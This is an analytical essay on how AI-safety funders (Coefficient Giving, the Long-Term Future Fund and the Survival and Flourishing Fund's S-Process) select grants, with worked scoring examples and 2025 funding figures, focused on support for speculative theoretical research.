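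Open Philanthropy (2025) also invited theoretical work. One of its favoured areas was estimating rare misbehaviour, as the researcher in the example above wanted to do, and it recommended this area especially to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Another area covered the mathematics of why neural networks learn some things more easily than others. Applicants in that area had to check their claims against real networks. Staff wrote that experiments were usually a more sensible way to answer questions about today's models, but acknowledged that experiments can't answer everything and that theory may become more necessary as AI systems become more capable.

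Open Philanthropy set a high bar for research on agency and intelligence, which is close to the agent foundations work described earlier. It said the topic had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Applicants needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and staff preferred work with some connection to experiments.

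The other two high-bar areas were new kinds of AI system that would be easier to understand, and "moonshots", the call's name for entirely new plans for making superintelligent systems safe. Of everything in the call, moonshots come closest to Karnofsky's ideal grant. Open Philanthropy was "extremely far from certain" that existing research would be enough, and thought that few people had tried anything else. By its own reasoning, it should have been looking hard for strange new ideas. But applicants had to show that the central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback, and that they had made progress before in a field where feedback is scarce.

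This caution is defensible, because if one moonshot in fifty is any good and the staff can't tell which, they have to fund all fifty to be sure of getting it. Hits-based giving works much better for a funder who can rule out most of the bad bets. As a partial solution, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants, which would pay someone for three or six months to develop a moonshot into a full proposal. These grants are a cheap way to learn more about an idea, but they allow very little time to make a new approach to superintelligence look tractable.

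Researchers whose work didn't fit any of the 21 areas could still apply. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some of them, but it gave priority to the listed areas and set aside no fixed share of the money for other work. It also admitted that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. Unsolicited proposals appear to do much worse. The organisation puts their historical success rate at about 1–2%, according to application guidance reproduced by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, although the figure may not reflect AI safety in particular.

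Coefficient Giving's other calls leave different gaps. A separate Open Philanthropy call covered better tests of what AI systems can do, partly because outside evaluators have too little access to the systems. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised funding to bring new people into work on AI risks. Project Tailwind, the scheme for founders, is open to problems that, in Coefficient Giving's words, "no one owns", and may suit an ambitious outsider better than a list of research areas. But it is for people who want to launch an initiative, and many theorists just want to think about a problem for a few years.

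A call for proposals can also change after people have applied. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its forecasting fund and would support fewer projects than planned from a call on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. It promised to evaluate the proposals it had already received.

### Where the money has gone

Coefficient Giving's first sizeable year of AI grants looked quite conventional. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in grants, half of which ($5.56 million) went to start a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms was to receive $2.4 million and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit then known for mathematical theory about how an ideal agent should reason, got $500,000,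 less than 5% of the total.

Even the grants to established professors at these universities were speculative, because the whole field was a long shot in 2016 and the subject might have turned out not to matter. Few philanthropists were thinking about AI risk at the time, and Karnofsky called it "a very long-time-horizon cause" with no tangible results yet. Coefficient Giving recalls that it gave its early grantees a lot of freedom to explore.

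Late in 2024, an outside reader of the public grants database counted $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year. About $19 million of it (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test AI systems. The other $9 million covered everything else, including theory, methods for understanding models and the training of new researchers, so theory received less than a third of the listed money, and probably far less. Excluding evaluations, the annual total had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

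These figures are rough because the reader classified most grants by their titles and, according to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, the database was missing some grants that had already been approved. Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 total at $46 million, which is $18 million more than the reader counted. If both totals cover the same kinds of grant, the share for evaluations could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on what the missing $18 million funded. Even 41% is large for a single type of work, but much of the evaluation funding came from one call for benchmarks, so 2024 may not have been a typical year.

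Coefficient Giving reports a total of $157 million for 2025 but doesn't divide it by type of research. Some theory did receive money. Open Philanthropy listed a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. But Coefficient Giving's account of its thinking suggests that most of the growth was elsewhere. It writes that by early 2025 more capable AI systems had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the field, which had once lacked useful research paradigms, now lacked money and talent. A funder who believes this has less reason to pay someone to look for a new paradigm.

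The preference for experiments doesn't have to conflict with hits-based giving, because a project can fail either by producing nothing or by producing something that turns out not to matter. Suppose a benchmark has a 95% chance of being finished and, if it is, a 5% chance of making an important difference. Suppose also that a theory has a 10% chance of working and, if it does, a 50% chance of making the same difference. Their overall chances of success are 4.75% and 5%, so the theory is slightly better. Both are more than 90% likely to fail in Karnofsky's sense, but the grant for the benchmark will almost certainly produce something.

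The staff member who replied to the 2024 count defended evaluations on similar grounds. Evaluations don't make an AI system safer by themselves, but clear evidence of what a system can do might persuade people to accept costly safeguards. That is a bet on how companies and governments will respond. A researcher who takes a job building evaluations risks little if the bet fails, because the finished work still counts in the next grant application.

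## How the Long-Term Future Fund selects small grants

Unlike Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund mostly waited for people to apply. Applicants could propose almost anything that might reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

### From rounds to rolling applications

At first the fund took applications only a few times a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes one of these rounds in detail. The managers took applications for about a month, received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and reopened applications for another two weeks. They then voted independently and talked until they agreed on a list of 21 recipients. The grants totaled $875,150, with a median of $30,000.

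The Centre for Effective Altruism still had to approve each grant. It refused a $20,000 grant for preventing burnout among people in the field, first because the request didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and later because a revised version fell outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor made the grant instead.

Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, pushed to let people apply at any time. She thought this was a big improvement because it brought in projects that other funders missed because they had fixed deadlines or a narrower scope. It also greatly increased the fund's workload. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023.

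### One investigator and a score

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, written in August 2023 by fund managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, describes how the Long-Term Future Fund selected grants at the time. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5. The charity that legally housed the fund then carried out legal and financial checks and paid the grant.

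Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50% of those that the managers did not reject almost at once. It paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. These acceptance rates are far higher than the 1–2% that Coefficient Giving has reported for unsolicited proposals, although the two funders probably received different kinds of proposal.

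Few people evaluated each application. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, collected answers from several managers. One said that two or three people usually evaluated a grant, with more for large or borderline grants. Another said that a single manager judged the vast majority of grants, and the chair then checked the decision.

Managers mostly used the score to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, and didn't try to be precise about obvious cases, so it was not an estimate of expected value. If two applications were both clearly good enough, their scores might not show that one could turn out to be a hundred times as valuable as the other.

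Averaging can also hurt a project that divides opinion. Suppose one manager gives an application 5 and two others give it 1. The average is about 2.3, so the application passes at a threshold of 2.0 but fails at 2.5, whereas one that all three rate at 3 passes either way. Karnofsky had worried about this sort of compromise. The fund's shortage of staff partly protected strange ideas from it, since an investigator who loved one often had to persuade only the chair. But an idea the investigator disliked often had nobody else to argue for it.

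### What the managers said about failure

In a public question session in December 2020, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the fund practised hits-based giving and would support projects that were "likely not to work out", but would not want to renew a grant if it was "clearly not working". Renewals therefore tended to face a higher bar than first grants, so the fund tolerated failure across its portfolio but very little from any one grantee.

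The same manager said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the applicant had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option. Slow research often shows neither strong progress nor clear failure.

One argument for taking risks on first grants was that organisations avoid hiring someone who might be either excellent or hopeless, because firing people is bad for morale. The fund could pay that person to work alone for a while, and they would then have a portfolio to show employers. Another manager liked the idea of the fund specialising in something closer to venture funding, with larger funders taking over once a project was established. The fund had little choice about this, because supporting just three organisations at $500,000 a year would have used up nearly all its budget. A growing project would soon have to convince other funders, however patient the managers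 were.

Several of the managers also worked on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related fund with almost the same scoring system. Its *Our grantmaking process* also compares its approach to venture capital, giving the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore but that might change national policy. It notes that an investor in a failed company usually loses only the investment, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development or making a dangerous system look safe. The managers therefore tolerate projects that achieve nothing, but try to screen out those with a high chance of serious harm.

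The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also value what they can learn from a grant. Their main example is the $39,000 the fund gave in 2019 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. At the time, other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts. The managers wanted to find out whether videos could work, and now consider the grant one of their better ones.

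Miles himself was a fairly safe bet, though. By the time of the grant, his own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the channel Computerphile often had more than 100,000. A funder can also see within weeks whether people are watching a video. His success is good evidence for trying unfashionable ideas, but little evidence of how the fund would treat a theorist with no audience or results.

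### Just above and just below the line

To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and worked out how far down the list the fund could go with different budgets. They then combined real applications into fictional ones to protect applicants' identities. The table gives one example from each funding level.

| Money available for six months | Approximate threshold | Fictional grant that becomes affordable |
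|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A highly recommended theoretical computer scientist spends a year looking for new ways that AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A researcher with a machine learning PhD spends a year on a new way of understanding models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A recent master's graduate works with a senior researcher on safety evaluations for nine months ($75,000) |
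| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A computer science PhD moves into agent foundations for a year, after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A student travels to present a paper that the managers don't think is very useful ($2,000) |

The theoretical computer scientist and the would-be agent foundations researcher both have PhDs and want a year of funding. But the fund would support the first even if it were nearly out of money, and the second only at the lowest threshold it had ever used. Zhang and Parikh don't explain the individual scores. The most obvious difference is track record, since the first applicant has strong recommendations and the second had a disappointing earlier grant. The second applicant's higher budget (by $30,000) and change of subject may also have counted against them. Still, this is the closest case in the list to a theorist asking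 for patience after a failure, and the fund would have rejected it in August 2023, when the threshold was 2.9.

Mentorship probably decided the master's graduate's application, since the description mentions only talent and a senior collaborator, not a research record. The application cleared the funding threshold at 2.5 but not at 2.9.

In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictional cases, all of which it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Some of the applicants were past grantees. One had spent a year on a language model that plays chess, producing a dataset and some initial analysis, and wanted $25,000 to continue. Another asked for $50,000 to spend nine months studying what language models know and building lie detectors for them. This applicant had two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading conference. Their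 earlier grant from the fund had been "fairly successful but not in the top 5%" of the previous year's outputs.

The fund turned down the lie detector researcher, who had a concrete plan and had done well with the previous grant. That is consistent with hits-based giving, but it means researchers choosing a project may not get further funding even if the project is moderately successful.

The same list includes someone who asked for $130,000 for a year of independent theoretical work. They had written several well-received posts, so their record was probably not the main problem. Their plan covered topics from collective identity to ways of making AI systems accept correction, and it cost more than twice as much as the theoretical computer scientist's. The fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for when a smaller grant would get them over the threshold. It also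 said that grants just above the threshold looked much like those just below it, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any one rejection.

A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more borderline cases without revealing which it had accepted. All nine applicants had some achievements, from papers in major venues to a series of more than 50 interviews. One applicant requested $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The fund was at least willing to consider a three-year project seriously, though this applicant also had published research and experience testing large models.

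### Unproven people with odd ideas

Zhang described a common borderline applicant in the August 2023 post. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants money for perhaps six to twelve months of independent research on a project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers find unexciting. The applicant seems above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application would just clear a funding bar of 2.0 and fall a little short of 2.5. To do better, the applicant would need a stronger record or signs of unusual talent or dedication.

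An applicant's chances were much better if a manager liked the idea. In 2019, fund manager Alex Zhu recommended grants of $30,000 each to three people doing independent theoretical work. Nikhil Kunapuli was looking for lessons about AI safety in how ecosystems survive mutations. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and can't represent internally. David Girardo drew on abstract mathematics and neuroscience to study how minds represent hierarchies of concepts. Zhu didn't cite any published AI safety research by the three in his explanations of the grants. He thought their ideas were promising and said he learned a lot about the subject whenever he talked to them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to judge the quality of the results.

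At least in 2019, an unproven applicant with an odd idea could pass the fund's review if one manager was convinced. The managers later wrote that they tried to be "very willing to fund weird things" that they themselves believed could matter a great deal. This approach still excludes applicants whose ideas are too strange for any manager to believe in.

Endorsements from trusted researchers could sometimes outweigh a fund manager's doubts about a project. Oliver Habryka thought Alex Turner's work on limiting the side effects of AI systems was very unlikely to solve the central problems. He still recommended a $30,000 grant in 2019 because he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and because researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and he would not have recommended it without their endorsement. Four years later, Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions,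 but he thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. He particularly wanted to reward work that had shown him he was at least partly wrong. Bergal and colleagues list a further $220,000 that the fund had approved for a year of Turner's research.

Vanessa Kosoy's grant is the clearest example of the fund supporting slow theoretical work. She works on a mathematical account of how an AI system could learn and still be safe. The fund gave her $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. Habryka admitted that he had engaged relatively little with the central theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and her contributions to other discussions. The fund was evidently patient with work that its managers barely understood, but Kosoy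 already had a reputation and an earlier grant of a similar size.

The fund often used small grants to test less established people. One manager said in Zhang's question session that much of the expected benefit from funding a borderline alignment researcher came from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good. This is a sensible way to look for talent, but a researcher can fail a six-month test just by choosing a problem that takes three years.

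### When donations fall

The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was about 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a major source of funding. The managers then raised it to 2.5, and by August 2023 it had reached 2.9. At 2.5, they would have refused 28% of their grants from earlier in 2022, assuming their scores were consistent over time.

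In early July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had about $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. Earlier measures had not saved enough, so the managers put the lowest-scoring 40% or so of the grants above the funding threshold on hold. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. The two organisations were trying to become more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy now offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

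The Long-Term Future Fund moved money between months but generally didn't try to save it from one year to the next, partly because donors had complained in the past about funds that were slow to spend. So when donations fell, it had to raise its threshold for grants.

In theory, a higher funding bar shouldn't make a funder more cautious, because a long shot can still outscore a safe project. Some of the first grants excluded would have been quite dull, such as a workshop on project management. But an unproven applicant rarely gets a very high score, because the managers have so little evidence to judge. People like Zhang's recent graduate score close to the bar, so raising it modestly excludes many of them. The fund also decided to concentrate nearly all its limited money on AI alignment, which would have helped an alignment theorist and hurt almost everyone else.

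Existing grantees could do everything they promised and still lose their funding, because what had happened to the fund's donors had raised the threshold. Someone who won a one-year grant in August 2022 would have needed to clear about 2.0, but the threshold would have been 2.9 by the time they applied for another.

Decisions also slowed. The managers delayed deciding on some applications in the hope of new donations, and spent longer on borderline cases because each grant now displaced a better one. EA Funds has since noted that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, even if they would do less good there.

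### Bergal's view of the fund

Bergal announced in 2023 that she would step down as chair, and published an account of how the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications multiplied. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the average over its whole history was 54 days because a few applicants had waited a very long time. She accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to those applicants.

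Much of the trouble came from relying on part-time managers. Most worked three to ten hours a week and put their main jobs first, and many soon left. Bergal had to assign applications, track deadlines and check decisions that only one manager had made, so work piled up waiting for her. The managers also talked to each other much less about grants. In her words, the culture went from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

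Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed public explanations of grants, and let grantees ask the fund not to report their grants at all. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees did so. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) counts another 13 in the following eleven months, plus 25 who asked for anonymity. Bergal thought the privacy had brought in better applications, and she cared more about making good grants than about explaining them. The policy may have been the right choice, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about how many of the risky grants failed.

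Her overall verdict was positive, though she was judging her own work. The fund had been one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and it had supported Miles and Kosoy as well as the training programme that became MATS. She said most of her criticisms concerned how it treated applicants and grantees, and she saw no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined.

### Where applicants go now

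According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers moved almost all the applications pending at the fund's 2026 closure to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and those applicants don't need to apply again. The managers are also still considering live applications for part of the remaining money, and have promised every applicant an answer. They may pass promising applications to the Transformative AI Fund, including some they have decided not to support.

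Lightcone Commons accepts applications continuously but makes decisions in rounds, which it hopes to hold about every three months. It offers money to individuals and companies as well as charities. Its evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. An idea that only one evaluator likes could therefore get funding if a donor trusts that evaluator enough.

The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the old arrangement. Anyone can apply at any time without an introduction, and EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Its full-time staff should be able to reply more reliably than Bergal's volunteers could. But the manager who announced the old fund's closure doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep knowledge of a field, and thinks it is hard to become confident in promising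 ideas that are overlooked or "low status" without that knowledge. The new fund may therefore give an unknown theorist a faster answer, but the person assessing the application may be less able to follow the theory.

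## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns several judges' views into grants

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so two lukewarm managers could block an application that a third loved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process so that one enthusiastic judge, called a Recommender, could get such an application funded. The fund says the process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that every Recommender is excited to fund.

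### From curves to grants

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". A Recommender evaluates an applicant by drawing a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downwards. A theorist's first $100,000 might keep her from taking a job in industry, the next $100,000 might pay for a collaborator, and a third might go mostly unspent. A funder can use a single score to decide whether to make a grant, but a curve also shows the point at which to stop adding money.

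The Recommenders then meet to discuss and revise their curves. In a 2023 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they chose what to discuss by approval voting, in which everyone votes for as many topics as they like. They could change their curves until the end of the last meeting.

Jaan Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much good he thinks the next dollar would do if a particular Recommender decided where it went. For example, he might want the Recommender he trusts most to direct the first $2 million, and then split any further money between that Recommender and another. The software simulates many such ways of delegating the money.

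Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a Recommender in four rounds, describes the central step of the calculation in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Everyone takes turns giving money to whichever applicant they currently value most. Each gift moves that applicant further along everyone's curve, so the next dollar to the same applicant usually looks less valuable.

At the end, Tallinn can adjust the amounts and fund projects rejected in the S-Process. Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes some grants without asking for applications.

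### Two judges and three applicants

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. The applicants are a theory group, a team building a benchmark, and a training course. For simplicity, money comes in blocks of $50,000, and no applicant can use more than three. The table shows how much good each Recommender expects from each applicant's first, second, and third blocks.

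| | Theory group | Benchmark team | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 9, 8 | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Average | 5, 4.5, 4 | 8.5, 7, 5.5 | 7.5, 6, 4.5 |

Ann and Ben now take turns:

1. Ann gives a block to the theory group (10). Ben gives one to the benchmark team (10).
2. Ann gives the theory group another (9). Ben now prefers the course's first block (9) to the benchmark team's second (8).
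3. Ann gives the theory group a third (8). Ben goes back to the benchmark team (8).

The theory group ends up with $150,000, the benchmark team with $100,000 and the course with $50,000.

Suppose the funder ignores the turns and puts each block wherever the average is highest. The benchmark team gets $150,000, the course gets $100,000 and the theory group gets only $50,000. If the funder had $250,000 instead of $300,000, the theory group would get nothing.

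Averaging hurts the theory group because Ben's zero halves Ann's valuation. In the S-Process, his zero only means that he spends his own share elsewhere. This greatly helps a theorist whose work few people understand, because she can get funded by convincing one judge even if the others are indifferent.

However, Ann's power depends on how much money the funder trusts her to direct. If she directed only $50,000 and Ben directed $250,000, the theory group would get $50,000, the same as under averaging.

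The results of such a round are also easy to misread, because a judge may give nothing to a project she values. Ann valued the benchmark team's first block at 7 but gave the team nothing because she had better uses for her share. The same can happen with a judge who uses an average. Suppose a third judge, who uses the average of Ann's and Ben's valuations, has one more block to give at the end. The benchmark team's third block has an average value of 5.5 and the course's second has 6, so the course gets the money. A list of contributions would then show a zero from the third judge for the benchmark team, even though the team had the highest average valuation at the start.

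### The 2025 round

In 2025, the fund divided its twelve Recommenders into three tracks. Six were in the Main Track. Three were in the Freedom Track, which concerns the danger of concentrated power, and three were in the Fairness Track, which concerns people AI might leave behind. A Synthetic Mean Recommender, much like the average judge in the example, used the average of all twelve people's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence.

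| Source of recommendation | Amount | Share of the $34.33 million |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $14.97 million | 44% |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $13.99 million | 41% |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $1.80 million | 5% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | 10% |

The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each. The fund doesn't explain why the Freedom Track ended up with so much more. Tallinn may have trusted its members more than he expected to, or adjusted the amounts at the end. The tracks' names only loosely describe what they funded, because Recommenders in all of them evaluated applications outside their own theme. More than half of the money went to applicants who had requested neither special track.

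The results look like those of a system that doesn't require agreement. Of the 88 grantees, 30 got their whole recommendation from a single track, though, as the example shows, this doesn't prove that the other tracks disliked them. The company Ovelle Bio is a clearer case, because it got $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders wanted to disown the grant publicly.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly protects applicants whom many judges like but nobody puts first. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI, and more than half of the money for the Centre for the Governance of AI. However, it had only a tenth of the round's money, which limited how much it could give such applicants.

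### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's zero

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for $1,607,000. The Freedom Track, which had three judges, accounted for $1,561,000 of that, or 97%. The Main Track added $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender added nothing.

The zero from the average judge may mean that the twelve Recommenders, taken together, had a low opinion of the institute, or that the Freedom Track had already met most of the institute's needs. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

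The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grantees, including SecureDNA, a biosecurity project that got $1.5 million, nearly all of it from the Main Track. But the Synthetic Mean Recommender sometimes added to a large grant from the tracks. The AI Futures Project got $144,000 from it on top of almost $1.9 million from the Main and Freedom Tracks.

The Main Track contributed only 3% of the grant, which is some evidence that the average valuation was low. It would probably have contributed more if most of its six members had been keen on the institute. But two of them worked there, Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Nate Soares as president. The fund doesn't explain how it treated their views of their employer, and excluding those views could have lowered both the Main Track's contribution and the average.

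Settling the matter would require comparing how much the average judge valued the institute's first dollar with the value of the least valuable dollar the fund gave to anyone else. The fund publishes the resulting sums but not the curves used to produce them, although Recommenders are free to share their own.

### Small theoretical programmes

Theorists did better in the S-Process than one might expect from the argument about lone champions. The Main Track, the Freedom Track and the average judge gave money to six small programmes close to agent foundations.

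| Programme | Main | Freedom | Synthetic Mean | Total recommended | Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (technical research) | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 | $20,000 |
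| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |

Eisenstat's programme received more than twice as much as Wentworth's, and its support was spread fairly evenly. These are substantial sums for research that can go years without a visible result. But the six programmes together received about $1.59 million, which was less than 5% of the round and slightly less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received alone.

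We shouldn't read too much into this list, since it contains only the winners, and an unknown number of other theorists may have applied and failed. The winners may also have been lucky in their judges. Soares has worked on agent foundations himself, so he is one of the few people who can tell whether a strange definition is leading to progress. The fund changes its Recommenders from round to round, and a panel without anyone like him might treat the same application quite differently.

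### Speculation Grants and the 95% figure

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a researcher with three months of funding left, so the fund also makes Speculation Grants. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, called Speculators, who can approve requests at any time of year. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

Every application to the fund automatically includes a request for one of these grants. If the request succeeds, the applicant gets some early money and the application is guaranteed to be eligible for the main evaluation, where the Recommenders have to at least skim it.

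According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, and a Speculation Grant is the normal way to get there, so it doesn't show how likely an applicant is to receive one. Suppose 1,000 groups apply, Speculators approve 200, and Recommenders choose to look at five more. About 98% of the 205 evaluated applications would have a Speculation Grant, but only 20% of all applicants would have received one.

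Recommenders can add an application that no Speculator approved, which the fund calls whitelisting, but they rarely do. Oliver Habryka, who has worked on the S-Process software, wrote in a discussion of the rules that he wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone that Speculation Grants are "optional in any meaningful way". A theorist may therefore need to convince two people, first a Speculator and then a Recommender.

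The fund later deducts the early money from the final recommendation. Wentworth's $200,000 Speculation Grant, for instance, was part of his $258,000, so he could get more than three quarters of his money before the round ended. If the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps all of it. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a Speculation Grant of $235,000, while the Recommenders thought it should get $85,000. Seven grantees received more than the recommended amount in this way in 2025, at a total cost of $0.59 million.

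This is a modest form of tolerance, because a grantee can plan around a Speculator's decision without worrying that the Recommenders will reverse it, though it doesn't extend to the grantee's next application.

### Money that depends on other donors

In the 2025 round, the fund made matching pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the round's money, to 29 organisations. These pledges pay out only if other donors give too. The applicant chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar.

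The recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consisted of a $215,000 Speculation Grant and a pledge to match up to $1,392,000 in outside donations dollar for dollar until 31 December 2025. If other donors had given $500,000 by then, the institute would have received $715,000 from the grant and the match.

The rates make a large difference to how hard the money is to earn:

| Organisation | Maximum pledge | Paid per outside dollar | Outside money needed |
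|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2,876,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,392,000 | $1 | $1,392,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $3 | $90,000 |

Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-Process, because the algorithm counted the good that the outside money would do. The fund wants grantees to rely on more than one donor, which is sensible for a field so dependent on Tallinn and on Coefficient Giving's main donors. But the boost helps organisations that can raise money from the public or other wealthy people. A theorist still working out a definition has much less to show those donors than a well-known organisation does.

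None of the six theoretical programmes in the earlier table had a matching pledge, so their money didn't depend on raising more from other donors. But $206,000 of the $276,000 for Timaeus, another research group, was a pledge of 75 cents for each outside dollar. To receive the full pledge, Timaeus needed to raise about $275,000 by the end of September 2026.

### Mowshowitz on being a Recommender

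Mowshowitz was one of the three Freedom Track Recommenders in 2025. In his first round, in 2021, he struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes many of the organisations behind them as "growing beyond our ability to support them".

Recommenders' time has not kept up with the number of applications. They are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 they faced more than 200 applications, even after the fund had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. That leaves about nine minutes for each application, before allowing for any meetings. Mowshowitz has always spent more than the expected time, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants. He still felt badly short of time, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down"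 under the number of applications.

Some of the trouble came from the procedure. Recommenders had to return to every application several times, often in short sessions that he found unproductive. They also had to express many conflicting considerations as one number, the value of the next dollar. He didn't know how to fix this without making the process even more complicated.

In 2024 and 2025, Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb, because he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. This probably favors applicants whom a Recommender already knows or whose case is easy to grasp. A newcomer with a difficult mathematical idea might need an afternoon of a judge's time just to explain why the problem matters. The algorithm lets one enthusiastic judge prevail, but that only helps the newcomer if a judge has time to understand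 the idea.

He nevertheless viewed the process favourably overall. He thought that new philanthropists tend to choose safe projects that are easy to understand, or to give their money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes, and that they miss small and weird opportunities. He believed that a general version of the S-Process could reduce these problems. He had also worried that the power to direct money would spoil his friendships and conversations, but this hadn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

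The core of the process has changed little since 2021, apart from a preliminary round of evaluation. The Recommenders now have better software, including a feature that uses AI to suggest improvements to their notes, based on a checklist of seven things that made earlier notes useful. Mowshowitz found that the new tools helped a lot, and that improvements made during the 2026 round were already saving time.

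### The 2026 round

The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divided the year's planned budget into $14–28 million for the Main Round and $6–12 million for the three theme rounds. The Main Round again had Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks with the same number of Recommenders as in 2025.

Some of the judges work mainly on explaining AI to the wider public. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, a podcast host and one of the six Main Track Recommenders, urged his audience to apply. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten announced in *Open Thread 428* that he also planned to help evaluate grants.

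According to Shapira's summary, Tallinn's top funding priority was to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Tallinn wanted to fund "restrictive" work, which would slow or limit AI, for example through liability laws, speed limits on training or a global off switch. He also wanted to fund "constructive" work, which would try to make advanced AI turn out well if it arrives anyway, for example by giving systems quantitative safety guidelines that people can read. Theoretical research fits best in the constructive category, where it competes with work as varied as AI health technology and safety controls built into computer chips.

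As of 7 October, the Main Round's results did not appear to be public. The fund planned to pay the grants before the end of the year.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons partly to fix the problems that Mowshowitz describes. It runs the S-Process for many funders in quarterly rounds. Applicants should usually hear back about two months after the deadline and receive the money within another month.

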